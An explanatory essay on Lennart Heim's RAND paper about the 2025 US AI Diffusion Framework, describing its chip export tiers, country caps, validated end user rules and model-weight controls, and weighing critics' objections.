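# Lennart Heim's RAND paper on the US AI Diffusion Framework

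## What did the AI Diffusion Framework require?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, was a United States export regulation of January 2025. It set how many advanced AI chips companies could ship to each country in the world, and which AI models they could send there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in the last week of the Biden administration. On 14 January, a day after the rule took effect, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, published a guide to it. Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, asked how the United States and its partners could stay ahead in AI, manage the security risks and still let useful technology spread, and explained the rule as an attempt to do all of this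 by controlling computing power. (In May 2025 BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and announced that it would rescind it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a law firm's summary.)

### Chips, compute and export licences

Training an AI model means feeding it large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model's design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but it produces nonsense without trained weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. Training and running a model both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. AI chips are processors that do many of these operations at once, and Heim calls the computing power they provide "compute". Developing a leading model takes thousands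 of these chips working together for months.

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. BIS can announce in advance that it expects to approve certain applications (a "presumption of approval") or deny them (a "presumption of denial"). It can also create licence exceptions, which let exporters skip the application if they meet set conditions. US law also covers some chips that never enter the United States. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, is covered if certain American technology or software was used to make the chip or the factory's equipment.

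BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The framework covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, plus some weaker chips with high performance for their area. It exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, unless the buyer was located or headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. An Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's converts it to H100-equivalents, so a newer chip with twice the TPP uses up twice as much of the allowance.

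### The controls before 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for shipping advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. In October 2023 it extended the chip controls to the other countries under a US arms embargo and to a wider group that included Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also began to require a licence for shipping the chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In October 2024 BIS eased the rules for data centres by opening its validated end user (VEU) programme to them, so that it could vet an operator once and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

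Under the earlier controls, a cloud company could still send any number of H100s to most countries, including Poland and Brazil, without a licence, as long as the chips weren't ultimately for an embargoed buyer. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), explains that BIS extended its controls from small numbers of chips in hostile hands to large numbers of chips anywhere because training a leading model takes a large cluster.

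### Who was in which tier

BIS required a licence for advanced chips to every destination in the world, with exceptions. A buyer's access depended on its location and on where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. BIS worked with lists of countries, and the word "tier" comes from commentators. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likens the three groups to first class, coach and no ticket.

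The Tier 1 list has 19 names. Two are in North America (the United States and Canada) and twelve are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway). The other five are Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The list includes only ten of the European Union's 27 members. The White House fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to 18 allies and partners because it doesn't count the United States.

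Companies in Tier 1 could buy as many chips as they liked without a licence if their ultimate parent also had its headquarters in Tier 1, so the French subsidiary of an Emirati company did not qualify. Each buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to transfer the chips to companies outside Tier 1, and not to rent such companies enough compute to train a model above the framework's threshold for model weights. The exporter had to file that certificate with BIS only for buyers whose purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

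Tier 3 comprised Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its strict rules for these places, with a presumption of denial for advanced chips. The presumption also applied to Tier 3 companies operating abroad.

All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore, Poland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and well over a hundred more. For most of them, a licence requirement for AI chips was new. Nearly all of the framework's rules concerned Tier 2 countries.

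### Small orders and the country cap

A university or hospital in Tier 2 would normally have used the exception for small orders. It let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting toward the national limit. BIS counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent company, so splitting an order among subsidiaries did not raise the limit. The exception did not cover sales through distributors, and the exporter had to notify BIS before any single shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). Since the allowance renewed every January, a buyer that used all of it each year could have received about 5,100 H100s by the end of 2027. The White House said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders fell under the exception's limit. That may well be true, but the share of chips could be lower, because one purchase by a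 large cloud company can include more chips than hundreds of small orders combined.

A buyer that wanted more and had no special status needed an ordinary licence, which was subject to the country cap. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and would refuse applications after that. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027 and applied to the installed stock, so chips that failed or left the country no longer counted. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count either, nor did chips passing through a private company's factory or warehouse on their way to customers elsewhere, which had a separate exception. Every application had to include a purchase order, and a licence would normally lapse after a year, which made it hard to reserve part of a country's allowance on speculation.

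The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, from India to the Solomon Islands, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *The Parting Blow*. That works out at about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 16 in the Solomon Islands. A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule has a list for countries that had given these assurances, which was empty when BIS published it.

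### Validated end users

The country cap of 50,000 H100s was shared among all ordinary buyers in a country, which left little for companies that wanted to build large data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered these companies Validated End User (VEU) status, and split its October 2024 VEU programme into Universal and National versions. Chips sent to either kind of VEU did not count against the country cap, as BIS confirmed in its FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

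Only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 could get Universal VEU status, in practice mainly the American hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. One authorisation covered data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. The company had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. The framework limited how the company could spread its chips around the world but set no fixed ceiling on their number.

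National VEU status was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3. It covered a single country, and a company that wanted to operate in a second one needed a second authorisation. It also came with a ceiling that rose over time:

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (million TPP) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
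| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The ceilings apply to the total number of chips installed, so a company with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter to reach that quarter's ceiling of 60,000. Every TPP figure is an exact multiple of 15,825, which suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drew up the schedule in H100s and converted it afterwards. BIS said it estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, then set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate. Several National VEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own ceiling. A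 Tier 2 country with three of them could have hosted 960,000 H100s in 2027, on top of the 50,000 allowed under its cap.

In return, the company took on a long list of duties, set out in a supplement to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A VEU's data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government security standard for unclassified data in the cloud, and an outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The core server areas could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless an alarm system could bring a response within 15 minutes. The company had to vet its staff, keep a chain of custody for chips in transit, and rid its supply chain of advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese and other Tier 3 makers. If it held the weights of a model above the framework's threshold, it had to store them on devices that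 carried no other organisation's data and limit the outbound data rate on every connection to those devices.

A VEU had to report to BIS twice a year how many chips it had and where they were. It had to keep its records for five years and open its records and facilities to inspection. A National VEU also had to list its customers and explain how it could verify that the chips were still in the authorised country, for example by measuring how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server. BIS could revoke the status of a company that broke the conditions.

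A VEU also needed permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold outside Tier 1, or to rent out compute for such training to a company from outside Tier 1. But a VEU in Tier 2 could serve even the most advanced finished models to customers over the internet.

### Where a Universal VEU could put its compute

A Universal VEU headquartered in the United States had to keep at least 50% of its total AI compute in the United States and at least 75% in Tier 1, including the United States. It could put at most 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A Universal VEU from a partner country such as Japan had to follow the same 75% and 7% rules but did not have to keep a minimum share in its home country. The shares applied to all AI compute owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, measured in TPP. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rules were meant to concentrate the training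 of the largest models in the United States and countries it trusted.

Under the framework, an American company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents worldwide had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Using the full Tier 2 share therefore required at least four countries, since three could hold only 210,000. The limits rose with the company's total, so to place 100,000 H100-equivalents in one Tier 2 country, it had to own about 1.43 million worldwide. This made growth in Tier 2 countries depend on growth in the United States and partner countries.

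A company headquartered in Abu Dhabi cannot become a Universal VEU, however secure its data centres are. It needs separate National VEU authorisations for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, each subject to the ceilings in the table. In 2027, this could allow it 320,000 chips in any one country, compared with 70,000 for the American company. One passage of the rule makes National VEU status conditional on an arrangement between the host government and the United States, while another says only that BIS "may" seek such assurances before granting it. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could withdraw the status.

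### Model weights

Chip controls don't stop anyone with access to an existing model's weights from copying them, so the framework put model weights under US export control for the first time. It covered closed models, whose weights the developer has not published, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

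The rule explains how to count the operations used to train a model. In a simple model with N weights, each piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the model and 4N on the way back, when the weights are adjusted, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with one trillion weights reaches the 10^26 threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data. Later rounds of training also counted. If a developer relied heavily on unpublished data from a second closed model, it had to add the operations used to train that model too. Otherwise a developer could have stayed under the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one.

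Sending controlled weights anywhere in the world required a licence, and BIS would presume denial for any recipient headquartered outside Tier 1. Under an exception, companies from Tier 1 could hold the weights in any country outside Tier 3, though facilities in Tier 2 had to meet the security standards. An American cloud company could keep a controlled model in its own data centre in the Emirates, but could not send the weights to an Emirati company without a licence that BIS expected to refuse. The control also covered models that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to US export rules.

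Published weights were exempt, whatever the size of the model. BIS judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model above 10^26 operations. Anyone could also train a published model further without bringing it under control, up to 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was more. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the larger number is the one in the binding text.)

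A further exemption could raise the threshold. The control did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a model when a comparable one was available for free.

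### Dates

The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS counted chips against the country caps from that day. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. VEUs had until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements on data-centre security, cybersecurity and staff vetting, and the same deadline applied to the security conditions for storing model weights. BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a regulation into force before taking public comments, and accepted comments until 15 May 2025.

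## How does Heim explain the framework's logic and direction?

Heim asks how the United States and its partners can pursue leadership, security and the spread of useful AI together. In the introduction, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, he divides the paper into a summary of the rule, an analysis of its rationale and a discussion of its strategic implications. The rationale is that compute gives the US government "a strategic leverage point" over how AI spreads globally. The implications include changes to the earlier export controls and a leading role for compute providers from Tier 1.

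Heim also argued the case in two podcasts that January. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* was a panel discussion. *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by Frazier, Heim and colleagues, was an interview for the legal publication Lawfare. In it, Heim said he had worked a long night to release the paper and its figures.

### Why compute gives the United States leverage

The argument starts from the claim that leading AI needs a great deal of compute. Developers also need data and algorithms, and Heim compared the three to the ingredients of a cake, which are all necessary but can vary a little in proportion. Only compute comes from a physical product, which a government can stop at a border.

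Heim's main support for this was the scaling laws, the observed pattern that bigger models trained on more data perform better. He estimated that the compute for a model above the framework's threshold of 10^26 operations would cost more than $100 million, and the hardware probably a billion. Heim thought it was still to be determined whether scaling had hit a wall, as some people were saying in January 2025, but he pointed to another source of demand for compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models produced long chains of reasoning before they answered, and the highest score on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI, had taken more than $20,000 of compute for a single task.

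DeepSeek, a Chinese company, complicated the argument by releasing an impressive model in December 2024. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, the other guest on the Lawfare podcast, had seen figures of about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips and $6 million for its training. Heim replied that AI models keep becoming more efficient, so DeepSeek's result might simply be on trend. Egan expected American companies to adopt similar improvements and apply them with more hardware. If they're right, a country short of compute could still build one very good model, but the shortage would limit how many such models it could train and how widely it could use them.

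Heim next claimed that the United States and its partners control the supply of the best chips. He told Frazier and colleagues that all the leading AI chips were American and made with American tools. The allies that matter for chipmaking were all in Tier 1. Egan added that the supply chain is so narrow that hardly any country would pay to build another one. She compared it to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners had spent eight or nine years complaining about their dependence on China without diversifying much. The comparison works for Brazil or Thailand but less well for China, which Egan herself said was already doing everything it could to catch up.

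Heim thought China could not yet supply other countries with AI chips in place of the United States. The best Chinese AI chip on the market, Huawei's Ascend 910B, was about four years behind Nvidia's, its software was worse, and a serious exporter would need hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. He also searched a database of AI models kept by the research organisation Epoch. He told ChinaTalk that he found only two systems trained on Ascend 910 chips among approximately 700, with the hardware known for 260. (On the Lawfare podcast he said two of 800, with 250 known.) By the ChinaTalk figures, Ascend chips trained a little under 1% of the models whose hardware is known.

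This evidence is fairly indirect, since a list of trained models doesn't show which chips a data centre in Malaysia has bought to run them. Heim had more direct evidence from a colleague's forthcoming survey of data centres around the world, which had found few with Chinese AI chips. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant on the ChinaTalk panel, said nobody had found a data centre outside China with Chinese chips equivalent to 10,000 to 20,000 H100s.

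If buyers can't get what they need elsewhere, the United States can attach conditions to what it sells them. Heim expected the conditions to include cutting ties with companies in Tier 3. He compared the arrangement to the banking system, where countries get access on demand but someone else can cut them off, and called it "weaponized interdependence".

Microsoft's deal with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to build data centres in the Emirates was a precedent. Heim said the American government had to decide its position on each country licence by licence and negotiate the terms in private. The framework at least made the terms public. Egan found this openness its most striking feature, because governments normally make such national security decisions in private.

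### From chips to compute

Heim told ChinaTalk that policy should govern computing power and who uses it, because chips are hard to control and people can smuggle them.

Selling a chip is a single event, and the seller has little control over what happens afterwards. Goodrich described reports that Nvidia physically inspected a data centre once to check that its chips were installed, and that the operators then packed up the whole data centre and shipped it out.

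A chip can serve the wrong customer without being moved, because customers can use chips remotely. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on the same panel that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. Heim's point was that China could keep using the chips even if they were all in another country.

Heim's answer was a continuing relationship between BIS and whoever runs the data centre. A VEU would keep reporting to BIS and would also check that its customers weren't passing the computing power on. Heim noted that cloud businesses already check their customers. For as long as the chips were running, BIS would then have a known company it could question, and it could revoke that company's VEU status.

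Heim didn't think the framework governed remote access in general. He told ChinaTalk that the rule did not cover the problem of Chinese companies using data centres abroad, and told Frazier and colleagues that it governed remote access "only a tiny bit". The main restriction was on renting out enough compute to train a model above the threshold. CSIS describes the framework as closing gaps in cloud access, a much stronger claim than Heim's.

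The gap in controls on remote access remained after the framework ended. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), BIS could restrict remote access by attaching conditions to chip export licences, but historically it has not done so. It has even less power over data centres in the United States, since selling chips to a company there is not an export. Carnegie suggests that the government may have had reasons to leave the gap open, since it can watch what Chinese technology companies are doing on American clouds and American providers keep the business.

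### Cloud companies as the main channel

Who the operators are matters a lot if BIS is going to rely on them. Heim said he trusted Microsoft more than a local operator to build a data centre in the Emirates, and thought giving Microsoft the easier route was clearly in the American interest. That route was universal VEU status, which G42 could not get. SemiAnalysis likewise sees the VEU system as a way to streamline access for a few trusted American hyperscalers and approved overseas providers.

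Heim saw the framework as building on the existing market. The big American cloud companies owned most of the world's AI compute and were already deploying it globally, and in his view they already met most of the security requirements. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said he was confident the company could comply. Heim thought Smith should have called the framework a "fantastic deal". He acknowledged that smaller providers and new entrants would find the security requirements harder to meet.

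He also thought the framework could reduce the total number of licences, even though it extended licensing to the whole world. Since October 2023, every shipment of advanced chips to the Emirates had needed its own licence, including every shipment to Microsoft's data centres there. One Universal VEU authorisation would replace all of those, and the exception for small orders would cover most minor buyers. BIS, which was short of money and staff, could then concentrate on the large data centres.

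Whether the framework would have reduced total licensing paperwork depends on who buys the chips. A large order from a Brazilian company had needed no licence before and would have needed one under the framework. If hyperscalers owned nearly all the chips going to Tier 2, the framework would have saved more paperwork than it added. Heim said that data was needed on this point and didn't claim to have it.

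The location shares required American hyperscalers to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and at least three quarters in Tier 1. Heim assumed that the government had "surely crunched these numbers" and knew that the existing shares were higher, probably by a lot. If so, the limits would have required little or no relocation in 2025. They were meant to stop compute from moving elsewhere later, especially to Gulf states with enough cash to attract any company.

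Goodrich illustrated the worry with the history of chip manufacturing. The American share of chip manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20% as governments in Asia paid companies to build factories there, and winning some of it back has cost billions. The framework's shares applied to each company separately, so a safe margin for the industry as a whole doesn't mean every company had one.

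### Where the framework was meant to lead

The framework encouraged Tier 2 governments to adopt American safeguards, which could double their country cap. Heim noted that the rule favored agreements between governments. He guessed that Washington would use these agreements to ask partners for some technological independence from China, as he believed it had done with the United Arab Emirates.

Tier 2 countries had no path to Tier 1. CSIS compared them to airline passengers in coach who could upgrade to business class but never to first. Heim also criticised this, telling Frazier and colleagues that Tier 1 was perhaps "a bit too rigid" and that he would have liked to see published conditions for joining it. Egan expected the Trump administration to move countries between tiers through bilateral deals.

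VEU status was also meant to spread security standards, because a cloud company that wanted to build large data centres in Tier 2 would have had to meet those standards there. Heim called the explicit requirements for protecting model weights unprecedented. He said they belong in a rule about chips because someone who steals a trained model's weights no longer needs the chips used to train it.

Moving a chip between American data centres is not an export, so the framework's conditions didn't apply in the United States, where developers train and run most of the leading models. Heim knew of no equivalent domestic requirement for model weights, and he wanted one. He thought hacking was a more likely threat than physical theft.

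The thresholds would have needed regular revision because chips improve exponentially, so more and more of them exceed any fixed threshold. Heim told ChinaTalk that if AI turned out fine over the next three years, the threshold should clearly go up, and that if development accelerated, there might be reasons to keep the controls.

### Heim's cautions

Heim called export controls "a blunt tool". It is hard to write a rule that catches only the worrying uses of a general technology, and he expected the controls to become blunter. The framework excluded most gaming chips and ordinary data centres, but all new software seems to have an AI feature, and the chips in ordinary machines are getting faster. Eventually, he said, one of Apple's high-end desktop chips might reach the threshold, and somebody would have to decide whether it was dangerous.

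Heim was also unhappy that the framework left out the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the thresholds for China, and he wanted the controls extended to cover it. Anyone in Tier 2 could buy it freely, and as Rhodium Group notes, it didn't count against the country cap. BIS set its thresholds by processing performance, where the H20 is weak. But the chip has high memory bandwidth, so it moves data in and out of memory quickly, which helps a trained model produce long answers. Models like o1 get better results by reasoning for longer, so a chip that runs models well can also add to their capabilities.

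The US government dealt with the H20 separately and not very consistently. It banned exports of the chip to China in April 2025, but by August it was allowing them in return for a 15% fee, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*.

Heim thought the framework was most likely to fail if officials assumed "that because it's fine now, it will be fine in the future". If the United States was too strict and Huawei learned to export in volume, Tier 2 countries could buy from Huawei instead and would have less reason to accept US conditions. He wanted someone to review the evidence after six months, after a year and then every year, and thought the intelligence agencies should be involved. He was right to worry about this, because the US leverage in the rest of his argument depends on Tier 2 countries lacking another supplier.

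Heim also said the United States could not have the full benefits of both diffusion and security without giving something up. This answer is more modest than the paper's question suggests, since the question was how to achieve three goals at once. The framework gave up some diffusion for some security, and Heim presented this as the balance chosen by the officials who wrote it.

### Total compute and model rankings

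In late April 2025 Heim returned to the subject in an essay that RAND republished as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that this mattered less than people thought because the United States had far more total compute, which he considered the real advantage.

The essay compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products, sell them everywhere or spread its costs over a large volume. In the same way China could put enough chips into one important training run to compete with the best American model. It would have less compute left for other developers, for experiments and for serving customers at home and abroad. Heim also asked readers to think of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends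 on the chips available to run them. With roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could employ roughly ten times as many. (A chart in the essay gives the two countries 77% and 12% of total capacity, which is a ratio of about six.)

The essay makes the case for controlling compute easier to defend after DeepSeek, though it doesn't discuss the framework. If the purpose of the controls is to limit how much AI China can run and sell, a good Chinese model is no longer evidence that they have failed. But the case also becomes harder to test, because a country's stock of chips isn't public the way leaderboard scores are.

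The essay also complicates what Heim had said about Chinese supply in January. Huawei had obtained about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its Ascend chips, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a Chinese proxy company. Heim estimated that they gave China as much compute as about a million H100s, or twenty times the cap for each Tier 2 country. Even the highest estimates of smuggling were far lower, at tens of thousands of chips. Because TSMC made the dies, this isn't evidence that China could produce that many itself, but it shows how much compute could get past controls that already prohibited the sale.

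## Which objections to the framework hold up?

Most critics shared the framework's aim of keeping the United States ahead of China in AI but objected to its design, which BIS could have changed by redrawing the list of countries or raising a cap. A more fundamental objection is that limiting other countries' access to American chips mainly helps Chinese suppliers. If so, no choice of tiers or caps would have made the framework work. BIS abandoned the framework before most of its requirements applied, so later events can be used to test its assumptions but not to determine what its effects would have been.

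### Would buyers have turned to China?

In *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) made this argument for the cloud company Oracle, where he was an executive vice president. He wrote that countries without enough American chips would buy from other suppliers, above all China, rather than miss the AI boom. Chinese chips were worse, but buyers could make up for that by using more of them. The extra demand would also bring Chinese chipmakers money that their government would otherwise have to provide in subsidies. Oracle had an obvious interest here. According to CSIS, its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have put more of its compute there than the 7% the framework allowed in any one Tier 2 country.

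The argument works only if China has chips to sell. CSIS put Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. It also cited a projection that China would make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, about an eighth of the number of AI chips that American companies would install in the United States alone. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) had already concluded that China was unlikely to export chips while it couldn't make enough for itself.

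Rhodium Group was less sure that the shortage would last. It cited a press report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had raised the share of working Ascend chips from 20% to 40% in a year. Dutch and Japanese companies were also still servicing the machines in Chinese chip factories.

Customers who leave Nvidia also have to give up its software. CSIS expected the cost of moving data, rebuilding applications and retraining staff to become prohibitive over time. That cost helps Nvidia keep existing customers more than it helps it win new ones, since a government building its first AI data centre has little to move.

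Huawei has been courting such governments. Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that it offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips in August 2026. The sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, after more than a year of attempts. Together, the chips were roughly as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If each of those processors counted as about four H100s, the framework's exception for small orders would have let Egypt import a similar amount of computing power from Nvidia in one year without a licence. The US State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, and Lee (2026) reported in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that the United States came out ahead.

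Malaysia was also considering Huawei's chips for a $494 million national AI project despite an American warning, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026). Huawei was reportedly preparing to sell AI chips in South Korea, a Tier 1 country (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). On 30 November 2026, it began renting out clusters of its Ascend 950 chips to customers abroad, according to *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026). Renting lets Huawei serve foreign customers without shipping them chips, though we can't tell from the launch how much capacity it can offer.

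The total supply of Chinese AI chips is still small. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts Chinese production at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. Glueck's objection was therefore probably wrong for the period the country caps covered, which ran to the end of 2027. Tighter American limits would have increased demand for Chinese chips, but Huawei could not have met much of it. He was right that the demand exists. Egypt and Malaysia considered Huawei even without the caps. The objection will become much stronger if Chinese production grows.

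### The tiers and the European Union

Oracle's Glueck complained that the framework put Israel in the same category as Yemen. He also said that a leaked draft had listed 20 favoured partners, and that Switzerland and Poland had been dropped by the time BIS published the rule. Oracle's commercial interest does little to weaken this objection, because organisations with no data centres to protect made it too. CSIS noted that Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were missing from the list, though all had firmly supported American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It expected them to feel the slight "bitterly".

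Rhodium Group added that the framework split the EU's internal market. Companies in the EU can normally sell and invest across its internal borders, but only ten of the 27 members were in Tier 1. A German cloud company could have bought any number of chips for a data centre in Munich, while a Polish competitor would have needed National VEU status for a large one there because its headquarters were in Tier 2. The German company also could not have freely transferred its spare chips to a Polish customer.

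CSIS suggests that Washington may have wanted the list to include only partners whose export controls and enforcement were as strict as its own, and some dependable allies didn't qualify. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, similarly read Singapore's place in Tier 2 as a sign that Washington thought smugglers were sending chips to China through Singapore. Countries in the same tier would not all have fared alike, since some had companies able to win VEU status and governments willing to give assurances. Some Tier 2 countries gained, because buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip and could now use the exception for small orders.

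None of this explains why a country that improved its controls could not move up a tier. Before the rule came out, someone in the industry had warned Winter-Levy that country caps could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much the United States trusted each country. CSIS thought countries would be more offended because their tier was permanent. Few Tier 2 countries were likely to build leading models anyway, but they could still resent being told that they may not try.

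This objection holds up. BIS could have met it by publishing conditions for joining Tier 1, as Heim also wanted. This would have given governments a reason to tighten their controls without weakening security. CSIS proposed a new Tier 2A for countries with large AI investments at risk, which would get higher caps and quicker approval of National VEUs if they agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

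### Large cloud companies and their rivals

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the effect of the framework "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Their firm sells research on the chip and data-centre industries, so it had less at stake than Oracle. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has shaped a rule for its own benefit, but a rule can also benefit companies that had no hand in writing it. There is much better evidence that the framework favoured these three companies than that they shaped it.

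The large American cloud companies benefited mainly from timing. A company seeking VEU status had to meet 19 requirements, many of which they already met, and get approval from four government departments. A new operator in Malaysia might have borrowed billions to build a data centre and then had to make loan payments while it waited for permission to buy chips. CSIS expected such operators to lease their buildings to the large American companies, which could fill them with chips at once.

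Phillips-Robins and colleagues used a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Even a three-month delay would cost about $178 million. A smaller company with expensive loans could find such losses much harder to absorb than Microsoft would.

Patel and colleagues expected the biggest specialist AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, to keep growing despite the framework by building in Tier 1 and getting licences for Tier 2. They also thought that national AI projects, which often rent subsidised compute to local universities and startups, would grow only slightly more slowly and were too small to matter much globally. But a project that is insignificant globally can still be very important to the country paying for it.

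The main defence of the framework is that BIS can check a few large operators more easily than hundreds of small ones. Glueck unintentionally supported this defence when he argued that chips in a cloud company's data centre pose little risk because the company owns them and knows where they are and how customers use them. If he is right, BIS had good reason to send most chips through companies like Oracle.

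This defence works for the security requirements but not for the location limits. Under the 7% limit, a company could put more chips in Malaysia if it owned more chips elsewhere. Glueck objected that a given number of chips in a country is either a danger or it isn't, whatever the company has installed in Texas. The limits make sense as a way to keep most AI development in the United States, but they have little to do with how well a company guards its chips, and they favoured whoever was already biggest. (Glueck also claimed that the limits reduced 143 Tier 2 countries to three and a half, which is wrong. He divided the 25% total by the 7% maximum for each country, but a company could have put 1% in each of 25 countries.)

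### Thresholds that go out of date

The country cap was fixed until the end of 2027, while chips were improving quickly. CSIS calculated that the 50,000 H100s allowed under the cap were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, and to perhaps 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. This fixed amount of compute was a shrinking share of what a leading developer would use. According to Patel and colleagues, one cloud company could have used up a country's cap with a single cluster costing about $1 billion.

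BIS had anticipated this for National VEUs, whose ceiling was scheduled to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. It could have put the country cap on a similar schedule, so this part of the objection is easy to address. The threshold for model weights is harder to fix.

The framework's control on model weights began at 10^26 training operations, a threshold that had aged poorly by 2026. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote on X that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the statement. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that these operation counts included the training that follows a model's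 initial training on text.

If the framework had still been in force, its control on model weights would generally not have covered those models. Anthropic could have sent their weights to a company in Brazil or the Emirates without the licence it required for larger models. A data centre in Tier 2 would not have had to keep the weights on separate devices or limit the rate at which data left them. A Tier 2 company could also have rented compute from a VEU to train a similar model without BIS's permission.

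However, the largest Claude models may well have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, as a reply to backslashN's post suggested. Some models below the threshold by Anthropic's count might also have been above it by BIS's, because BIS sometimes added the operations of a second model whose output the developer had used.

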